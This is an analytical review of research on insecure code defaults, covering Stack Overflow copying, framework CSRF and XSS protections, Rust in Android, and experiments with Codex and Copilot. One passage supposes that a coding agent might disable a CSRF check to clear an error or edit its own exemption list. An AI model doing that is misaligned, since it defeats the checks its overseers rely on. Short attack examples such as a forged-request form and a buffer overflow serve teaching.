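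The empty check spread despite comments on the site warning against it, and overall, snippets with warnings appeared in more apps than snippets without them. This is probably because popular posts attract more readers, and so more copiers and more critics, not because warnings encourage copying. Insecure code has also remained on the site. Jallow and Bugiel repeated six studies of Stack Overflow code on newer data and found that four gave significantly different results, while the two by Fischer's team, on Java cryptography, stayed stable. They suspect that few users know enough cryptography to spot and correct such code.

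### The same tasks with different sources

Tracing cannot show what the developers would have written without Stack Overflow. Acar, Backes and colleagues, who also ran the Python library experiment, had already tested that, and they describe the work in a 2017 magazine article, *How Internet Resources Might Be Helping You Develop Faster but Less Securely*. They first surveyed 295 developers with apps on Google Play. The developers usually turned to search engines and Stack Overflow for help, and most who had looked up certificates or encryption said they solved those problems the same way as any other.

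The researchers then brought 54 Android developers, mostly students, into a lab and assigned each to one of four groups. The first could use only Stack Overflow, the second only Android's official documentation, the third only two books, and the fourth anything they liked. Everyone had four tasks, with 20 to 30 minutes for each, and the introduction didn't mention security. In one task the app had to connect to a server whose certificate named a different domain, so every participant ran into the kind of error that leads people to the empty check.

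| Source allowed | Working solutions | Secure | Insecure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official documentation | 21 | 18 | 3 |
| Stack Overflow | 35 | 18 | 17 |
| Books | 37 | 27 | 10 |
| Free choice | 29 | 19 | 10 |

Participants who used Stack Overflow produced working code for 67% of tasks, compared with 40% for those who used the official documentation. However, only 51% of the Stack Overflow group's working solutions were secure, compared with 86% for the documentation group. Both differences were statistically significant. The two groups, each with 13 or 14 people, produced the same number of secure working solutions, 18. Nearly all the extra programs that Stack Overflow helped people finish were insecure.

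So the documentation improved security mostly because insecure programs went unfinished, a benefit that would not last long in a real job. People restricted to it could often explain the secure approach but could not turn it into code, and they asked for Stack Overflow. People who could use any source visited the official documentation most, but often pasted a snippet from Stack Overflow as time ran out. About two-thirds of their working solutions were secure, which was not significantly different from the Stack Overflow group's rate.

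Some participants knowingly used insecure code. One said "I know this is a very bad idea" and used the snippet anyway. Participants assigned to use books did well on both measures, but only one person in the free-choice group opened a book.

Part of the problem was Stack Overflow's content. Participants visited 139 threads, of which 41 were relevant to a task. Twenty of those contained ready-to-use code, and in ten of them all of that code was insecure. Only three of those ten threads discussed the security consequences. Professionals finished slightly more tasks than other participants, but their working code was no more secure.

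The team also scanned 200,000 randomly chosen apps from Google Play. According to the abstract of the original 2016 paper, *You Get Where You're Looking For*, many of the participants' errors also appeared in these apps, "possibly" because of Stack Overflow.

Copying code improved the results in an experiment on password storage, which has its own section below. Whether copying helps or harms depends on which code is easiest to find.

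### Making the secure example easier to copy

The site could steer developers who copy its code towards more secure examples. *Stack Overflow Considered Helpful!* (Fischer, Xiao and colleagues, 2019) tried this with nudges, which change how choices are presented without removing any. Of the studies done before AI assistants, it is the closest to a test of making copied code secure.

The researchers first checked whether Stack Overflow had secure alternatives to its insecure code. Two experts labelled 10,558 examples from the site, and the researchers trained a neural network to recognise what a piece of cryptographic code was for and whether it was secure. The site had a secure method that did the same job for 6,402 of 6,442 insecure methods. For about three-quarters of the insecure methods, it had one that also looked very similar.

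The modified site used the network's classifications in four ways. A warning around each insecure example explained the fault. A list below the warning linked to secure examples with the same purpose. If the reader copied the insecure code anyway, the rest of the page blurred as a reminder. The site also moved posts with only secure code to the top of the search results, which the researchers called the default.

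Twenty-seven people, mostly students, then had an hour to write five pieces of Java code using only Stack Overflow as a source. Sixteen used the modified site and eleven used the ordinary one. The paper lists warnings, recommendations and reminders among what the first group received, but not the reordered search results. The experiment therefore provides evidence about warnings and reminders but little about the default, although the researchers describe defaults as the most effective kind of nudge.

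The two groups wrote working code about equally often. The odds that a solution was secure were about 2.5 times as high with the nudges, or 3.7 times after adjusting for the task and the participants' background. Most of the gain came from two tasks. When participants created an encryption key, 85% of solutions were secure with the nudges and 40% without. When they wrote their own certificate check, the figures were 77% and 33%.

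The published p-values for those two tasks are below 0.001, which looks too low. The percentages fit 11 of 13 against 4 of 10 for keys, and 10 of 13 against 3 of 9 for certificates. A chi-squared test on those counts gives p-values of about 0.03 and 0.04, respectively. The effect is probably real, since the analysis of all five tasks together supports it, but its size is very uncertain.

The other three tasks show the limits of such a system. Both groups chose ciphers well, so there was little to improve. For the initialization vector, 46% of the nudged solutions were secure. Four of the insecure ones came from code that the network had wrongly recommended. In the others, participants combined parts of two examples that were each secure into an insecure solution. For the TLS version, only 38% of the nudged solutions were secure, and every insecure one came from code with a clear warning on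 it.

Most of the effect seems to have come from the reminder rather than the recommended links, which participants clicked only 22 times in total. Both groups copied insecure examples at the same rate, about one for every four secure ones, but the nudged group then tended to discard the insecure code and look for something else, whereas the control group pasted it. The reminder appeared when developers copied the code, before they had built anything on it.

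### Human answers and model answers to the same tasks

Many developers now ask an AI model instead. *Open-Source Intelligence for Code Provenance* (Rashidi, 2026) compared 117 code samples from Stack Overflow answers with positive scores to 411 programs from nine open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The comparison covered 31 tasks, nearly all of them security-sensitive, such as storing passwords or setting up a login. The prompts were ordinary requests with no general instruction to be secure.

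Rashidi scored each sample by checking it against a short list of secure and insecure text patterns for its task. For password storage, a secure pattern matches the name of a slow, purpose-built function such as bcrypt, and an insecure one matches a fast hash such as MD5. The score is the share of secure patterns present minus the share of insecure ones, so it runs from −1 to 1. The models averaged 0.40 and the human answers 0.12.

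All 41 model-written programs for password storage, in Python, JavaScript and Go, used a strong hashing function. Only one of the six human answers (17%) did, and all six were in Python. It is plausible that models do better, since old answers keep their votes long after the advice has changed, but six answers in one language are too few to give a rate for Stack Overflow.

Models handled secrets worse than human answers did. In the tasks about logging in through another service, 29 of 80 model programs had a client secret (the app's own password for that service) written into the code, compared with none of 20 human answers. For session cookies, 20 of 40 model programs included the key that protects the cookies, compared with none of only four human answers. Rashidi attributes this to models writing complete programs, which fill in every detail that a human answer would leave to the reader.

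The harm depends on the secret. A made-up client secret doesn't work, so the developer has to replace it and may type the real one in the same place. A made-up session key works, so nothing forces the developer to change it, and an attacker who guesses it can forge a login. Developers presumably keep made-up session keys much more often than made-up client secrets. The models were able to keep secrets out of code. When the task was to load an API key, all 12 programs read it from outside the code. The models wrote secrets into programs when the request was about something else.

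PKCE, the login protection that no developer used in the Copilot experiment, shows a similar split. Rashidi reports that models reliably include it, and all 44 programs did in the tasks whose titles mention it. The titles of the tasks on logging in with Spring and Django, two web frameworks, don't mention PKCE, and 3 of 24 model programs had it. Only the second result measures the models' defaults, since the first measures how well they follow a request.

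Rashidi also writes that some models disable Spring's default protection against forged requests, in which a hostile page makes a logged-in user's browser send a command. The paper's own data contradict this. Its table of Spring answers from six models shows none disabling the protection, and in the full results none of 12 model answers did, compared with one of eight human answers. Two of the six models turned the protection on explicitly, and the other four left the default in place. A text pattern could miss an unusual way of disabling it, but nothing in the data supports the claim.

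Cross-origin rules decide what other websites may read from a service. According to Rashidi, human answers open the service to every website more often than models do. That holds in Python, but across all three languages the models did it more often, in 13 of 41 programs compared with 6 of 24 human answers. The program that Rashidi prints as the better model answer also admits every website, with a comment to restrict this in production.

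Several limits apply to the whole comparison:

- Ten of the 31 tasks have no human answers at all, and none of the others has more than eight.
- Two of the nine models contributed only five programs between them.
- The sample includes none of the closed commercial models behind the most widely used assistants.
- A pattern shows that a function's name is present, not that the code uses it correctly.
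- Model programs averaged 50 lines and human answers 14, so a model's program had more chances to match any pattern, secure or insecure.

Rashidi also gave the models 21 short insecure programs to fix, much as a developer might paste in a snippet from an old answer. Judged by the same pattern matching, the models repaired 77% of the cases. In another 16%, they removed the insecure code without adding the necessary protection, so a scanner that checks only for the insecure pattern would pass the result. The models nearly always fixed unsafe database queries and weak random numbers, but they correctly replaced an MD5 password hash in only 13 of 21 attempts. They did worse when they had to add a missing check, and fixed a path traversal flaw in Python in only 2 of 7 attempts.

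### Many sources or a few

In 2017, Fischer's team found 1,161 insecure Stack Overflow snippets, but 92% of the apps that contained any of them had the same empty certificate check. Stack Overflow was therefore less varied than is implied by the common worry that AI models replace many varied sources with a few shared ones, so that one bad default reaches more programs.

Models agree closely on some choices and vary on others. Every password program in Rashidi's sample used a strong function, whichever company had trained the model. If models agreed this closely on a bad choice, it would spread just as widely. But only half of the session-cookie programs had a key in the code, and average scores ranged from 0.26 to 0.62 among the seven models with at least 30 samples. The developer's choice of model matters, and the same model may answer differently the next time.

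Drawing on fewer sources doesn't by itself change the expected number of insecure programs. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100,000 programs draw on ten sources, each with a 10% chance of a bad default. On average, 10,000 programs will be insecure. If they all draw on one source with the same 10% chance, the average is still 10,000, but either all of the programs are insecure or none are. If all are, an attacker can use the same method against every one.

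A single AI model is also easier to correct than Stack Overflow. Thousands of volunteers would have to notice and rewrite insecure old posts, and the stable results for Java cryptography suggest that they haven't. A company can change what its model suggests to all users with one update, although an update can also remove a secure default. Neither correction fixes code that developers have already shipped.

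Rashidi did not follow any of the programs into released software, so the study cannot show how widely a model's choices spread. Repeating the 2017 tracing for model output would be hard because the matching relied on copies keeping the same structure and constants, and a model can implement the same insecure choice differently each time.

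## Defaults in web frameworks and programming languages

A default in a copied snippet or an accepted model suggestion affects one program, while a default in a web framework or programming language affects every site or program built with it. Frameworks also differ in which protections they switch on by default, so researchers can compare the sites built on them.

### Escaping what visitors type

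Suppose the photo site lets visitors comment on pictures. The developer writes a template, which is a page with gaps that the server fills in:

```html
<p>{{ comment }}</p>
```

Cross-site scripting (XSS) is a flaw that lets an attacker run code in other users' browsers. For example, an attacker might post a comment containing a program in a `<script>` tag. If the server inserts the comment into the page unchanged, the browser of everyone who opens the page runs the program, because nothing marks it as a visitor's text. The program can then read the victim's data on the site or act in the victim's name.

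Escaping prevents it by replacing characters that have a special meaning in web pages. For example, `<` becomes `&lt;`, which the browser displays as an ordinary `<`, so visitors see the attacker's program as text. In frameworks with automatic escaping, such as Django for Python, the server does this to everything between the double braces. A developer who wants the raw value writes `{{ comment|safe }}`. In React, a popular JavaScript library, the equivalent is `dangerouslySetInnerHTML`.

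Developers sometimes need these bypasses. If a site lets visitors use bold type or links in comments, escaping would display the raw tags instead. The developer then has to turn escaping off and pass the comment through a sanitizer, a function that keeps harmless tags and removes scripts.

### Tokens against forged requests

When a customer logs in, the server gives the browser a cookie that identifies the session. The browser traditionally attaches that cookie to every request it sends to the site, even if a page on another site triggered the request. An attacker can therefore put this on a page of their own:

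```html
<form action="https://photos.example/albums/delete" method="post">
  <input type="hidden" name="album" value="42">
</form>
<script>document.forms[0].submit()</script>
```

Suppose an attacker's page contains a form for deleting a customer's album on a photo site. If the customer opens the page while logged in to the site, the browser submits the form with the customer's cookie, and the site deletes the album. This attack is called cross-site request forgery (CSRF).

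The usual protection is a token, a random value that the server puts in every form it sends out. The server rejects any submission without it. The attacker's page can send requests to the photo site, but the browser blocks it from reading that site's pages, so it can't get the token.

In *Where We Stand (or Fall)*, Likaj, Khodayari and Pellegrino examined 44 popular frameworks in five programming languages. Eleven had CSRF protection on by default, 17 had it built in but off by default, and 16 had none built in. Some of the protections were faulty, and in three frameworks, CakePHP, Vert.x-Web and Play, an attacker could bypass the protection completely.

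Cookies can also have a SameSite setting that stops the browser from attaching them to some or all requests from other sites. Ten of the frameworks turned it on by default, and some browsers now apply a version of it. A missing token is therefore not always a vulnerability, so the counts of missing tokens below are upper bounds on the number of vulnerabilities they cause.

### Ruby on Rails and the GitHub incident

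Ruby on Rails, a framework for the language Ruby, used to save developers work in a way that turned out to be dangerous. Suppose a settings page has one box, for the user's name. The code that saves the form could be this short:

```ruby
@user.update_attributes(params[:user])
```

Here `params[:user]` holds every user field that the browser sent, and the method writes all of them to the database, a flaw called mass assignment. The page has a field only for the name, but an attacker can add another to the request by hand, such as `role` with the value `superadmin`. *How Homakov hacked GitHub* demonstrates this with one call that changes a user's name and makes the user a superadmin.

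Rails let developers list the fields a form could change, but accepted changes to every field if they listed none. Its security guide had explained the danger "basically forever", as Fresh Cup's *Double Shot #831* (2012) put it. According to jtimberman (2012), someone had asked the project three months earlier to require such a list by default in new applications, and the request was closed just days before the incident.

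GitHub, which hosts the Rails project's code, was itself a Rails application. On 1 March 2012 a developer, Egor Homakov, opened an issue with Rails about how common the flaw was. According to GitHub's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* (2012), he reported a vulnerability to GitHub the next day, and GitHub fixed it. He then found another in the form where users update the public keys that let them upload code. By adding a field to that form, he could attach his own key to a Rails team member's account.

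He did so at 8:49 a.m. Pacific time on 4 March. GitHub's *Public Key Security Vulnerability and Mitigation* (2012) reports that he then pushed a file to the Rails project as a demonstration, and that GitHub released a fix at 9:53. LWN reported that the file contained the line "another showcase of rails apps vulnerability." GitHub suspended his account and later concluded that he had meant no harm.

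Later that month, Rails 3.2.3 changed the default for newly generated applications, so that a form could change only the fields that the developer had listed. Existing applications kept the old behaviour. Rails 4, released in 2013, went further and raised an error if a developer passed the browser's fields straight to the database. The developer now has to write something like this:

```ruby
@user.update(params.require(:user).permit(:name))
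```

Writing `permit!` instead accepts every field. Reviewers can search for that word, whereas the old flaw consisted of a missing list.

### Nine teams and one website

Comparing frameworks is difficult because people use them to build different things. Finifter and Wagner avoided this problem in *Exploring the Relationship Between Web Application Development Tools and Security* by studying the entries to a programming contest, in which nine professional teams each spent 30 hours building the same community site. Three teams used Perl, three PHP and three Java, and each chose its own frameworks. One reviewer read all the code, and an automated tool attacked the running sites.

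Every site had at least one vulnerability, and there were 91 in total. Finifter and Wagner compared them with what the frameworks offered, which they ranked by how much the developer had to do:

| Support | What it takes to be protected |
|---|---|
| Always on | Nothing, and the developer can't turn it off without dropping the framework |
| Opt-out | Nothing, but the developer can turn it off |
| Opt-in | The developer turns it on once |
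| Manual | The developer calls a function every time |

Security functions that developers had to call themselves did little to prevent flaws. In 37 of the 91 cases, the team's own framework had a function that would have prevented the flaw. In 30 cases, the team had used the right function correctly elsewhere in the same site, so they knew about it but forgot to use it.

By contrast, Finifter and Wagner count only two flaws where the team's framework offered automatic support (opt-in or better). That figure looks too low, since their table lists four sites that did not use the opt-in support available for password storage. The contrast with 37 is also weaker than it seems, because few of the frameworks had automatic protection against XSS or database attacks, so teams had few chances to ignore it.

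The best evidence comes from session management, the handling of logged-in users. All seven sites whose framework automated it were secure, and both sites without such support were vulnerable. The result for cross-site request forgery (CSRF) has the same p-value (0.028) but is harder to interpret, because only two sites were safe, one with always-on protection and one whose framework offered only manual support. Finifter and Wagner call even their strongest results only suggestive, given nine sites, 19 hypotheses and no random assignment.

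In the same data, the reviewer found 71 of the 91 vulnerabilities and the tool found 39, with only 19 found by both. A company relying on the tool alone would have missed more than half.

They knew of no framework in any language that automatically enforced a site's rules about who may see what. Many apps built with AI lack such rules for their databases.

### Built in, but switched off

Peguero (2021), in *Impact of Frameworks on Security of JavaScript Applications*, hypothesized that applications have fewer vulnerabilities the closer a protection sits to the framework. One of her studies examined 170 open-source blogs and content management systems that had to display visitors' text with its markup, so escaping alone would not work because it would disable the formatting. Of the three template systems they used, AngularJS sanitizes such text by default, while with the other two, developers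 had to write or find a sanitizer.

| Template system | Projects | Vulnerable to XSS | XSS flaws per project |
|---|---|---|---|
| AngularJS | 51 | 6 (12%) | 0.2 |
| Jade/Pug | 65 | 25 (38%) | 1.1 |
| EJS | 54 | 23 (43%) | 1.8 |

This supported the hypothesis, but a study of CSRF protection did not. The Sails framework has CSRF protection built in, whereas Express developers have to install a plugin. Yet 14% of projects were protected in each group (15 of 107 for Sails and 15 of 109 for Express). More than half of the protected projects in each group were safe only because they didn't keep the login in a cookie, which rules out the attack. Only 7 Sails projects had turned on the built-in protection.

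Peguero's explanation is that AngularJS has its protection on by default and Sails has it off. Excluding the eight Sails projects that didn't need a token, developers kept the insecure default in 92 of the remaining 99 projects (93%). Many of these projects were probably hobby sites whose owners had little reason to care about security, so the rate in commercial software may be lower. The comparison still distinguishes having a security feature from having it on, which people often confuse.

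Changing a default can take years. Peguero also studied Electron, a framework for building desktop programs with web technology. Its developers proposed that version 5 turn on by default a protection that isolates a web page's code from the program's own, but this didn't happen until version 12. She ran a scanner on 141 Electron programs and discarded findings that only concerned best practice. Of the 1,216 possible vulnerabilities that remained, only 218 were real.

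### Django, Flask and the rate of overriding

*Behind the Curtain*, by Bozzolan, Calzavara and colleagues, is the largest comparison, covering about 1,200 open-source web applications written in Python. Of these, 882 used Django, which protects every form against CSRF unless the developer disables the protection. The other 307 used Flask, a minimal framework that leaves security largely to add-on libraries. Its usual forms library protects only forms built in a particular way, although one line of code can extend the protection to the whole site.

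| CSRF protection | Django | Flask |
|---|---|---|
| On everywhere | 63% | 10% |
| On, but switched off for some pages | 28% | 11% |
| Off, but switched on for some pages | 1% | 69% |
| Off everywhere | 8% | 10% |

More than a third of the Django applications had overridden the secure default somewhere, but most of the overrides were probably harmless. Bozzolan and colleagues searched the unprotected pages for sensitive ones, meaning pages that require a login and change the database. They found some in 27 of the 266 applications (10%) where developers had switched protection off selectively, and in 48 of the 122 (39%) where developers had switched it on selectively.

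If the 10% and the 39% hold for both frameworks, roughly 3% of the Django applications had left a sensitive page exposed, or 11% if we also count every application that had the protection off everywhere. For Flask, the range is 28% to 38%. Either way, a much smaller share of applications was exposed in Django, which has the secure default.

The gap could partly reflect who chooses Flask and for what. The true gap could also be larger, because the researchers excluded 141 applications that used no CSRF protection their tool recognised, and nearly all of these were Flask applications. Some may have had their own protection, but presumably many had none.

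An override in Django is also easy to spot, like `fully_trusted` in Python, because developers have to write `@csrf_exempt` above the page's code. In Flask the mistake is harder to spot, because a form built the ordinary way has no CSRF protection. The researchers found the word "delete" 122 times in the names of sensitive Flask pages without that protection.

Developers rarely change the default session protection in Flask's login library. The library can check on every request whether a session cookie has moved to a different device, but by default it does so only on pages the developer has marked. As a result, 92% of the Flask applications got no benefit from the check. Only 31 of 307 had ever changed the setting, mostly to strengthen it. Five had weakened it, some because users had trouble logging in.

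Django also has a default that backfired. When a developer starts a project, Django generates a long random secret key, which protects password resets among other things, but writes it into a source file. The researchers found keys in the source code of 41% of Django applications and 20% of Flask applications, and anyone could read them because all of this code was on GitHub. Django's keys were long enough more often than Flask's. AI models create the same weakness when they put session keys into their programs.

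### Why developers switch protections off

Spring Security, the standard security add-on for the Java framework Spring, turns on CSRF tokens by default to protect against forged requests. If a form lacks the token, the server rejects it with an error that does little to explain the problem to developers who have never heard of forged requests. *A UK Case Study on Cybersecurity Education and Accreditation* (2019) describes an analysis of 503 Stack Overflow posts about Java security. All the accepted answers to problems with this protection suggested disabling it, and one grateful reader wrote "I have no idea why it was enabled by default". People had used the same kind of fix for the untrusted-certificate error.

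*Coding Practices and Recommendations of Spring Security for Enterprise Applications* (2020) examined 28 Spring applications and found six recurring kinds of insecure customisation. It also found four major vulnerabilities in Spring Security's default settings.

Some framework designers choose insecure defaults because they know errors drive people away. *Insecure by Default* (Li and Evans, 2016) compared eight frameworks and found that most didn't set the flag that stops browsers from sending a cookie over an unencrypted connection. Developers usually test a site on their own computer without encryption, where the flag would break the login. Setting the flag by default only in production would avoid the problem, but it takes more work to design.

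### Google's code that doesn't compile

Kern (2025), in *Safe Coding*, traces many vulnerabilities to ordinary programming functions that are safe only under conditions not stated in the code, which developers break without noticing. Python's old `extractall()`, which was safe only for trusted archives, is one such function. Google leaves individual developers almost no choice by banning these functions and supplying replacements that are safe whatever the developer passes in.

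Wang, Bangert and Kern, in *If It's Not Secure, It Should Not Compile*, describe how this works for XSS that arises in the browser, when a page's own JavaScript handles text unsafely. This line is a typical example:

```javascript
keyword.innerHTML = untrustedInput;
```

A line of code that inserts a visitor's text directly into a web page can make the browser treat that text as part of the page's HTML. At Google, the compiler, which every developer has to run, rejects such a line. The replacement function accepts only values of a special type, `SafeHtml`. Developers can create these values from fixed text in the program, from a visitor's text that has been through a sanitizer, or from a template that escapes strictly. The compiler only checks the type, so it doesn't need to trace where the text came from, which is slow and unreliable in large programs.

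If none of this fits, the developer can ask for an exemption, and a security expert reviews the code. Over five months early in the rollout, the experts received fewer than eight requests a week from a company with tens of thousands of engineers. The compiler automatically exempted old files from new rules, but fewer than 1% of more than a million JavaScript files had an exemption by the end of 2020. The compiler also tries to suggest a fix when it reports a violation, which probably reduces the number of requests.

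One of Google's most actively developed products had ten reported XSS flaws of this type in the year before its team adopted the rules, two in the year the team was converting the code, and one in the year after. A drop that large is unlikely to be chance, but the team volunteered early and followed the practices strictly, and the counts depend on how many outside researchers were looking for flaws.

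Wang and colleagues acknowledge that other security measures could explain the company-wide decline in these flaws. But they point out that old, exempted code accounted for a growing share of the flaws that remained, even as the amount of that code shrank. A general improvement in testing or staff would have reduced flaws in old and new code alike, so the pattern suggests that the rules themselves kept flaws out of new code.

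Google has since helped add a similar check to browsers, called Trusted Types (Kotowicz, 2021). The browser blocks plain text in the dangerous places while the page is running, so the check also covers code that never went through Google's compiler. PortSwigger reported that security engineers had found no XSS of this type in the Google applications that adopted Trusted Types, including Google Contacts.

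### Memory safety

In the languages C and C++, a program manages its own memory, and mistakes there are among the most serious vulnerabilities. This is a classic one:

```c
char name[16];
strcpy(name, input);
```

The first line reserves 16 bytes. The second copies the input into them without checking its length, so a longer input overwrites whatever is next in memory. An attacker who chooses the input carefully may be able to take control of the program. Another common mistake is to use memory after releasing it, when it may already hold other data.

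A memory-safe language prevents these mistakes by default. Java and Python manage memory while the program runs. Rust gives programmers nearly as much control as C, but its compiler rejects code that could use memory after it has been released. A running Rust program also stops if it tries to read or write past the end of a list. A programmer who needs to bypass the rules, for example to access hardware directly, has to put the code in a block marked `unsafe`.

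### Android's record

Google began adding Rust to Android, its phone operating system, without rewriting the existing C and C++. It has published what happened to the share of Android's vulnerabilities that come from memory errors:

| Year | Share due to memory errors | Number of memory errors |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 76% | 223 |
| 2022 | 35% | 85 |
| 2024 | 24% | Fewer than 50 |
| 2025 | Below 20% | Not stated |

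The 2022 figures are from Google's *Memory Safe Languages in Android 13* (2022), and the 2025 figure is from Vander Stoep's *Rust in Android* (2025). The counts for 2019 and 2024 are from The Hacker News (2025). Google published the 2025 figure in November of that year, but it was probably close to final because vendors get 90 days to fix flaws before publication. According to ThreatDown, the counts come from Android's security bulletins and include critical and serious flaws reported by Google's staff or outside researchers. They therefore cover confirmed vulnerabilities in a released product, which few other studies of defaults can do.

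The number fell this far even though millions of lines of old C and C++ stayed in place. People find and fix some of the flaws in old code every year, so the total shrinks if developers add few new ones.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that people find a quarter of the hidden memory errors each year and that developers add 100 new ones. The number of hidden errors settles at 400, and people find 100 a year. If developers then switch languages for most new code and add only 20 errors a year, the number found falls to 80 in the second year, 65 in the third and 39 in the sixth, even if nobody rewrites the old code in the new language.

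### Did Rust cause the fall?

Rust can't explain most of the early decline. By 2022, the number of memory errors had fallen by 62%, but only about 21% of the new native code (C, C++ and Rust) in that year's Android release was in Rust. Vander Stoep's chart of Google's own additions also shows very little Rust before 2023. Even if the Rust code in the 2022 release had no memory errors, it could have cut new errors by only about a fifth. Other possible causes include better automated testing, a hardened memory allocator (the component that hands out memory), and more new features in Java and Kotlin, which are also memory-safe. In its 2022 post, Google warned that the correlation didn't prove causation.

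Rust is a more plausible cause of the later decline. Google's developers added about as much Rust as C++ in 2024, and slightly more Rust than C++ in 2025.

Comparing the code itself gives much stronger evidence. Google has found one memory-safety vulnerability in Android's roughly 5 million lines of Rust, or 0.2 per million lines. Its historical figure for C and C++ is about 1,000 per million. One vulnerability is a tiny sample, but even the upper end of a 95% confidence interval, about 1.1 per million lines, is roughly 900 times lower than the C and C++ figure.

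Some of that difference must come from other sources. People have had decades to search the C and C++ code and only a few years to search the Rust, and Google may have given the Rust components to its more careful engineers. These factors seem unlikely to explain a 900-fold difference, though, especially since we know how the compiler prevents these errors.

Letting developers bypass some of Rust's checks has not undone the gain either. About 4% of Android's Rust, or some 200,000 lines, is in `unsafe` blocks. If those lines were as prone to errors as C, we would expect about 200 vulnerabilities rather than one. Vander Stoep suggests that `unsafe` turns off fewer checks than people think and that reviewers check code marked `unsafe` more carefully.

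The single flaw was in CrabbyAVIF, a Rust library for reading images. Google caught it before public release, and the hardened allocator would have made it impossible to exploit on most devices. Rust made such errors rare, and the other defences helped catch those that remained. Google has kept those defences, so we can't tell from its results how Rust would do alone.

Memory errors in Android fell by more than three-quarters between 2019 and 2024, but total reported vulnerabilities fell by only about 30%. If the 223 memory errors in 2019 were 76% of the total, Android had about 290 reported vulnerabilities, of which about 70 had other causes. If the 50 memory errors in 2024 were 24% of the total, there were about 210, of which roughly 160 had other causes. Researchers may have turned to other kinds of flaw once memory errors became hard to find, in which case the 2019 count understates how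 many other flaws already existed. Either way, a default that greatly reduces one type of flaw leaves the others for attackers to use.

Developers may have kept using Rust partly because it didn't slow them down. Rust changes needed about 20% fewer revisions than C++ changes of similar size and spent 25% less time in review. Google rolled back medium and large Rust changes about a quarter as often as C++ ones. By contrast, the Python library Keyczar was secure, but few participants could get it to work.

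### What a compiler adds to a suggestion

The Rust compiler applies its rules every time someone builds the program, whether a person or an AI agent wrote the code. A coding assistant's secure suggestion isn't enforced this way. If an assistant writes a template with escaping on and the developer later wants bold text in comments, the developer can easily turn escaping off by adding `|safe`, and the program will still run. An agent that gets an error about a missing CSRF token might disable the check to get rid of the error, as people on Stack Overflow did.

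A rule's strength also depends on who can waive it. A Django developer can add `@csrf_exempt` without approval, and a Rust programmer can do the same with `unsafe`, but a developer at Google needs a security expert to approve an exemption. If a coding agent can edit both the code and the exemption list, the rule is only as strong as the agent's own default. A company that wants an assistant's secure choices to last could therefore have its build system reject unapproved uses of `|safe` or `permit!`, and keep that configuration where the agent can't change it.

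## Controlled experiments comparing developers with and without AI assistants

Developers can change or ignore what an AI assistant suggests, so a model's raw output is weak evidence of how secure the finished program will be. Earlier work had found that about 40% of Copilot's suggestions in risky situations contained security flaws. In *Lost at C*, Sandoval, Pearce and colleagues (2022) tested whether people with such a tool would write less secure code than people without one. Two other teams ran similar experiments at about the same time, and the three results ranged from clear harm to a possible benefit.

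All three experiments used AI tools that are now outdated. Two used versions of Codex, an early OpenAI model for writing code, and the third used Copilot, which was then based on Codex.

### Codex and five security tasks

Perry, Srivastava and colleagues (2023), in *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?*, randomly assigned 33 people to work with Codex and 14 without it. Two-thirds were undergraduates and 15% were professionals. They had up to two hours, could search the web, and knew that the problems were about security. The Codex group typed requests into a separate panel and copied over what they wanted to use.

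Two raters judged the security of each answer. The researchers dropped a sixth task because its wording was too vague.

| Task | Language | Secure with Codex | Secure without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encrypt and decrypt a text | Python | 21% | 43% |
| Sign a message | Python | 3% | 21% |
| Open files in one folder only | Python | 12% | 29% |
| Add a row to a database | JavaScript | 36% | 50% |
| Write a number with commas | C | 21% | 14% |

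The file task shows how an assistant can answer a security request and still leave the flaw. One participant asked Codex for a function that opens a file, then added that it must not open anything outside `/safedir`. Codex returned something like this, and the participant submitted it:

```python
def open_file(path):
    if not path.startswith("/safedir"):
        return None
    return open(path)
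```

The path `/safedir/../etc/passwd` passes the check but points outside the folder, as in the archive example. Participants who solved the task securely either already knew to resolve the path first or learned to from a web search. Perry and colleagues suspect that the Codex group searched less.

In the database task, Codex often built the command by inserting the user's text directly into it. This allows SQL injection, in which an attacker enters part of a database command as a name and the database runs it. Perry and colleagues write that 36% of the Codex group and 7% of the control group made this mistake, with a p-value of 0.041, but their table of results gives 21% for the control group. The p-value is consistent with 7%, which is one person out of 14. With 21%, or three people, it would be about 0.3, far from significant.

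The overall result is also weaker than the abstract's phrase "significantly less secure code". After the researchers pooled the five tasks and adjusted for security courses, student status and years of programming, the odds of a secure answer were about half as high with Codex, with a p-value of 0.056, just above the usual cut-off of 0.05. Encryption was the only single task with a low p-value after the adjustment (0.018), and it missed the stricter cut-off of 0.01 that the researchers applied because they were running several tests. Secure answers were less likely with Codex in four of the five tasks, so the harm was probably real, but the control group had only 14 people.

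On every task, the Codex group was on average more confident than the control group that its answers were secure. The participants who did worst trusted Codex most. On the file task, those with insecure answers gave it an average trust rating of 4.0, compared with 1.5 from those with secure answers.

### What people asked for and what they changed

Perry and colleagues logged every prompt, so they could compare how participants used Codex with the security of the code they submitted. Only 1% of the prompts mentioned security, and those seem to have come from two people. Nearly all the code Codex wrote was therefore what it produces by default, even though the participants knew the experiment was about security.

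Of the secure answers, 87% differed substantially from anything Codex had produced, while the insecure ones ranged from direct copies to heavy rewrites. On the encryption task, people without security experience copied 22% of Codex's outputs, while those with experience copied 9%. On the database task, the figures were 25% and 7%. On the message-signing task, both groups copied about 16%.

About a third of the prompts consisted largely of Codex's own previous output. Participants often accepted the results of these prompts, but they made up a much smaller share of the prompts that led to secure answers. One participant let Codex choose a library for signing messages, then repeatedly fed the code back in and kept using the same library. Prompts that included a function's name and parameters, or small helper functions, led to secure answers more often.

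Participants could also change the temperature, a setting that controls how much the model's answers vary. On encryption, 70% of those who left it alone gave insecure answers, compared with 20% of those who adjusted it. People who adjust settings probably also read the output more carefully, so this difference doesn't show that raising the temperature makes code safer. The same objection applies to the edits, because the experiment randomized access to Codex but not how people used it.

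### A shopping list in C

Sandoval and colleagues chose a setting where they expected an AI assistant to seriously harm code security. They asked students to write 11 functions for a shopping list in C, which is not memory-safe. The list was stored as a linked list, a chain of records in which each points to the next. Participants had two weeks and could use the internet. Of the 105 who signed up, 58 submitted code, and half of them had received suggestions from Codex as they typed.

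Three of the researchers read the code together for about 22 hours, without knowing who had written it, and marked every weakness. They called a weakness severe if its type was on MITRE's list of the 25 most dangerous.

| | Without Codex | With Codex |
|---|---|---|
| Functions that compiled | 139 | 204 |
| Severe weaknesses in them | 290 | 451 |
| Severe weaknesses per function | 2.09 | 2.21 |
| Functions that also passed the basic tests | 84 | 124 |
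| Severe weaknesses in them | 180 | 278 |
| Severe weaknesses per function | 2.14 | 2.24 |

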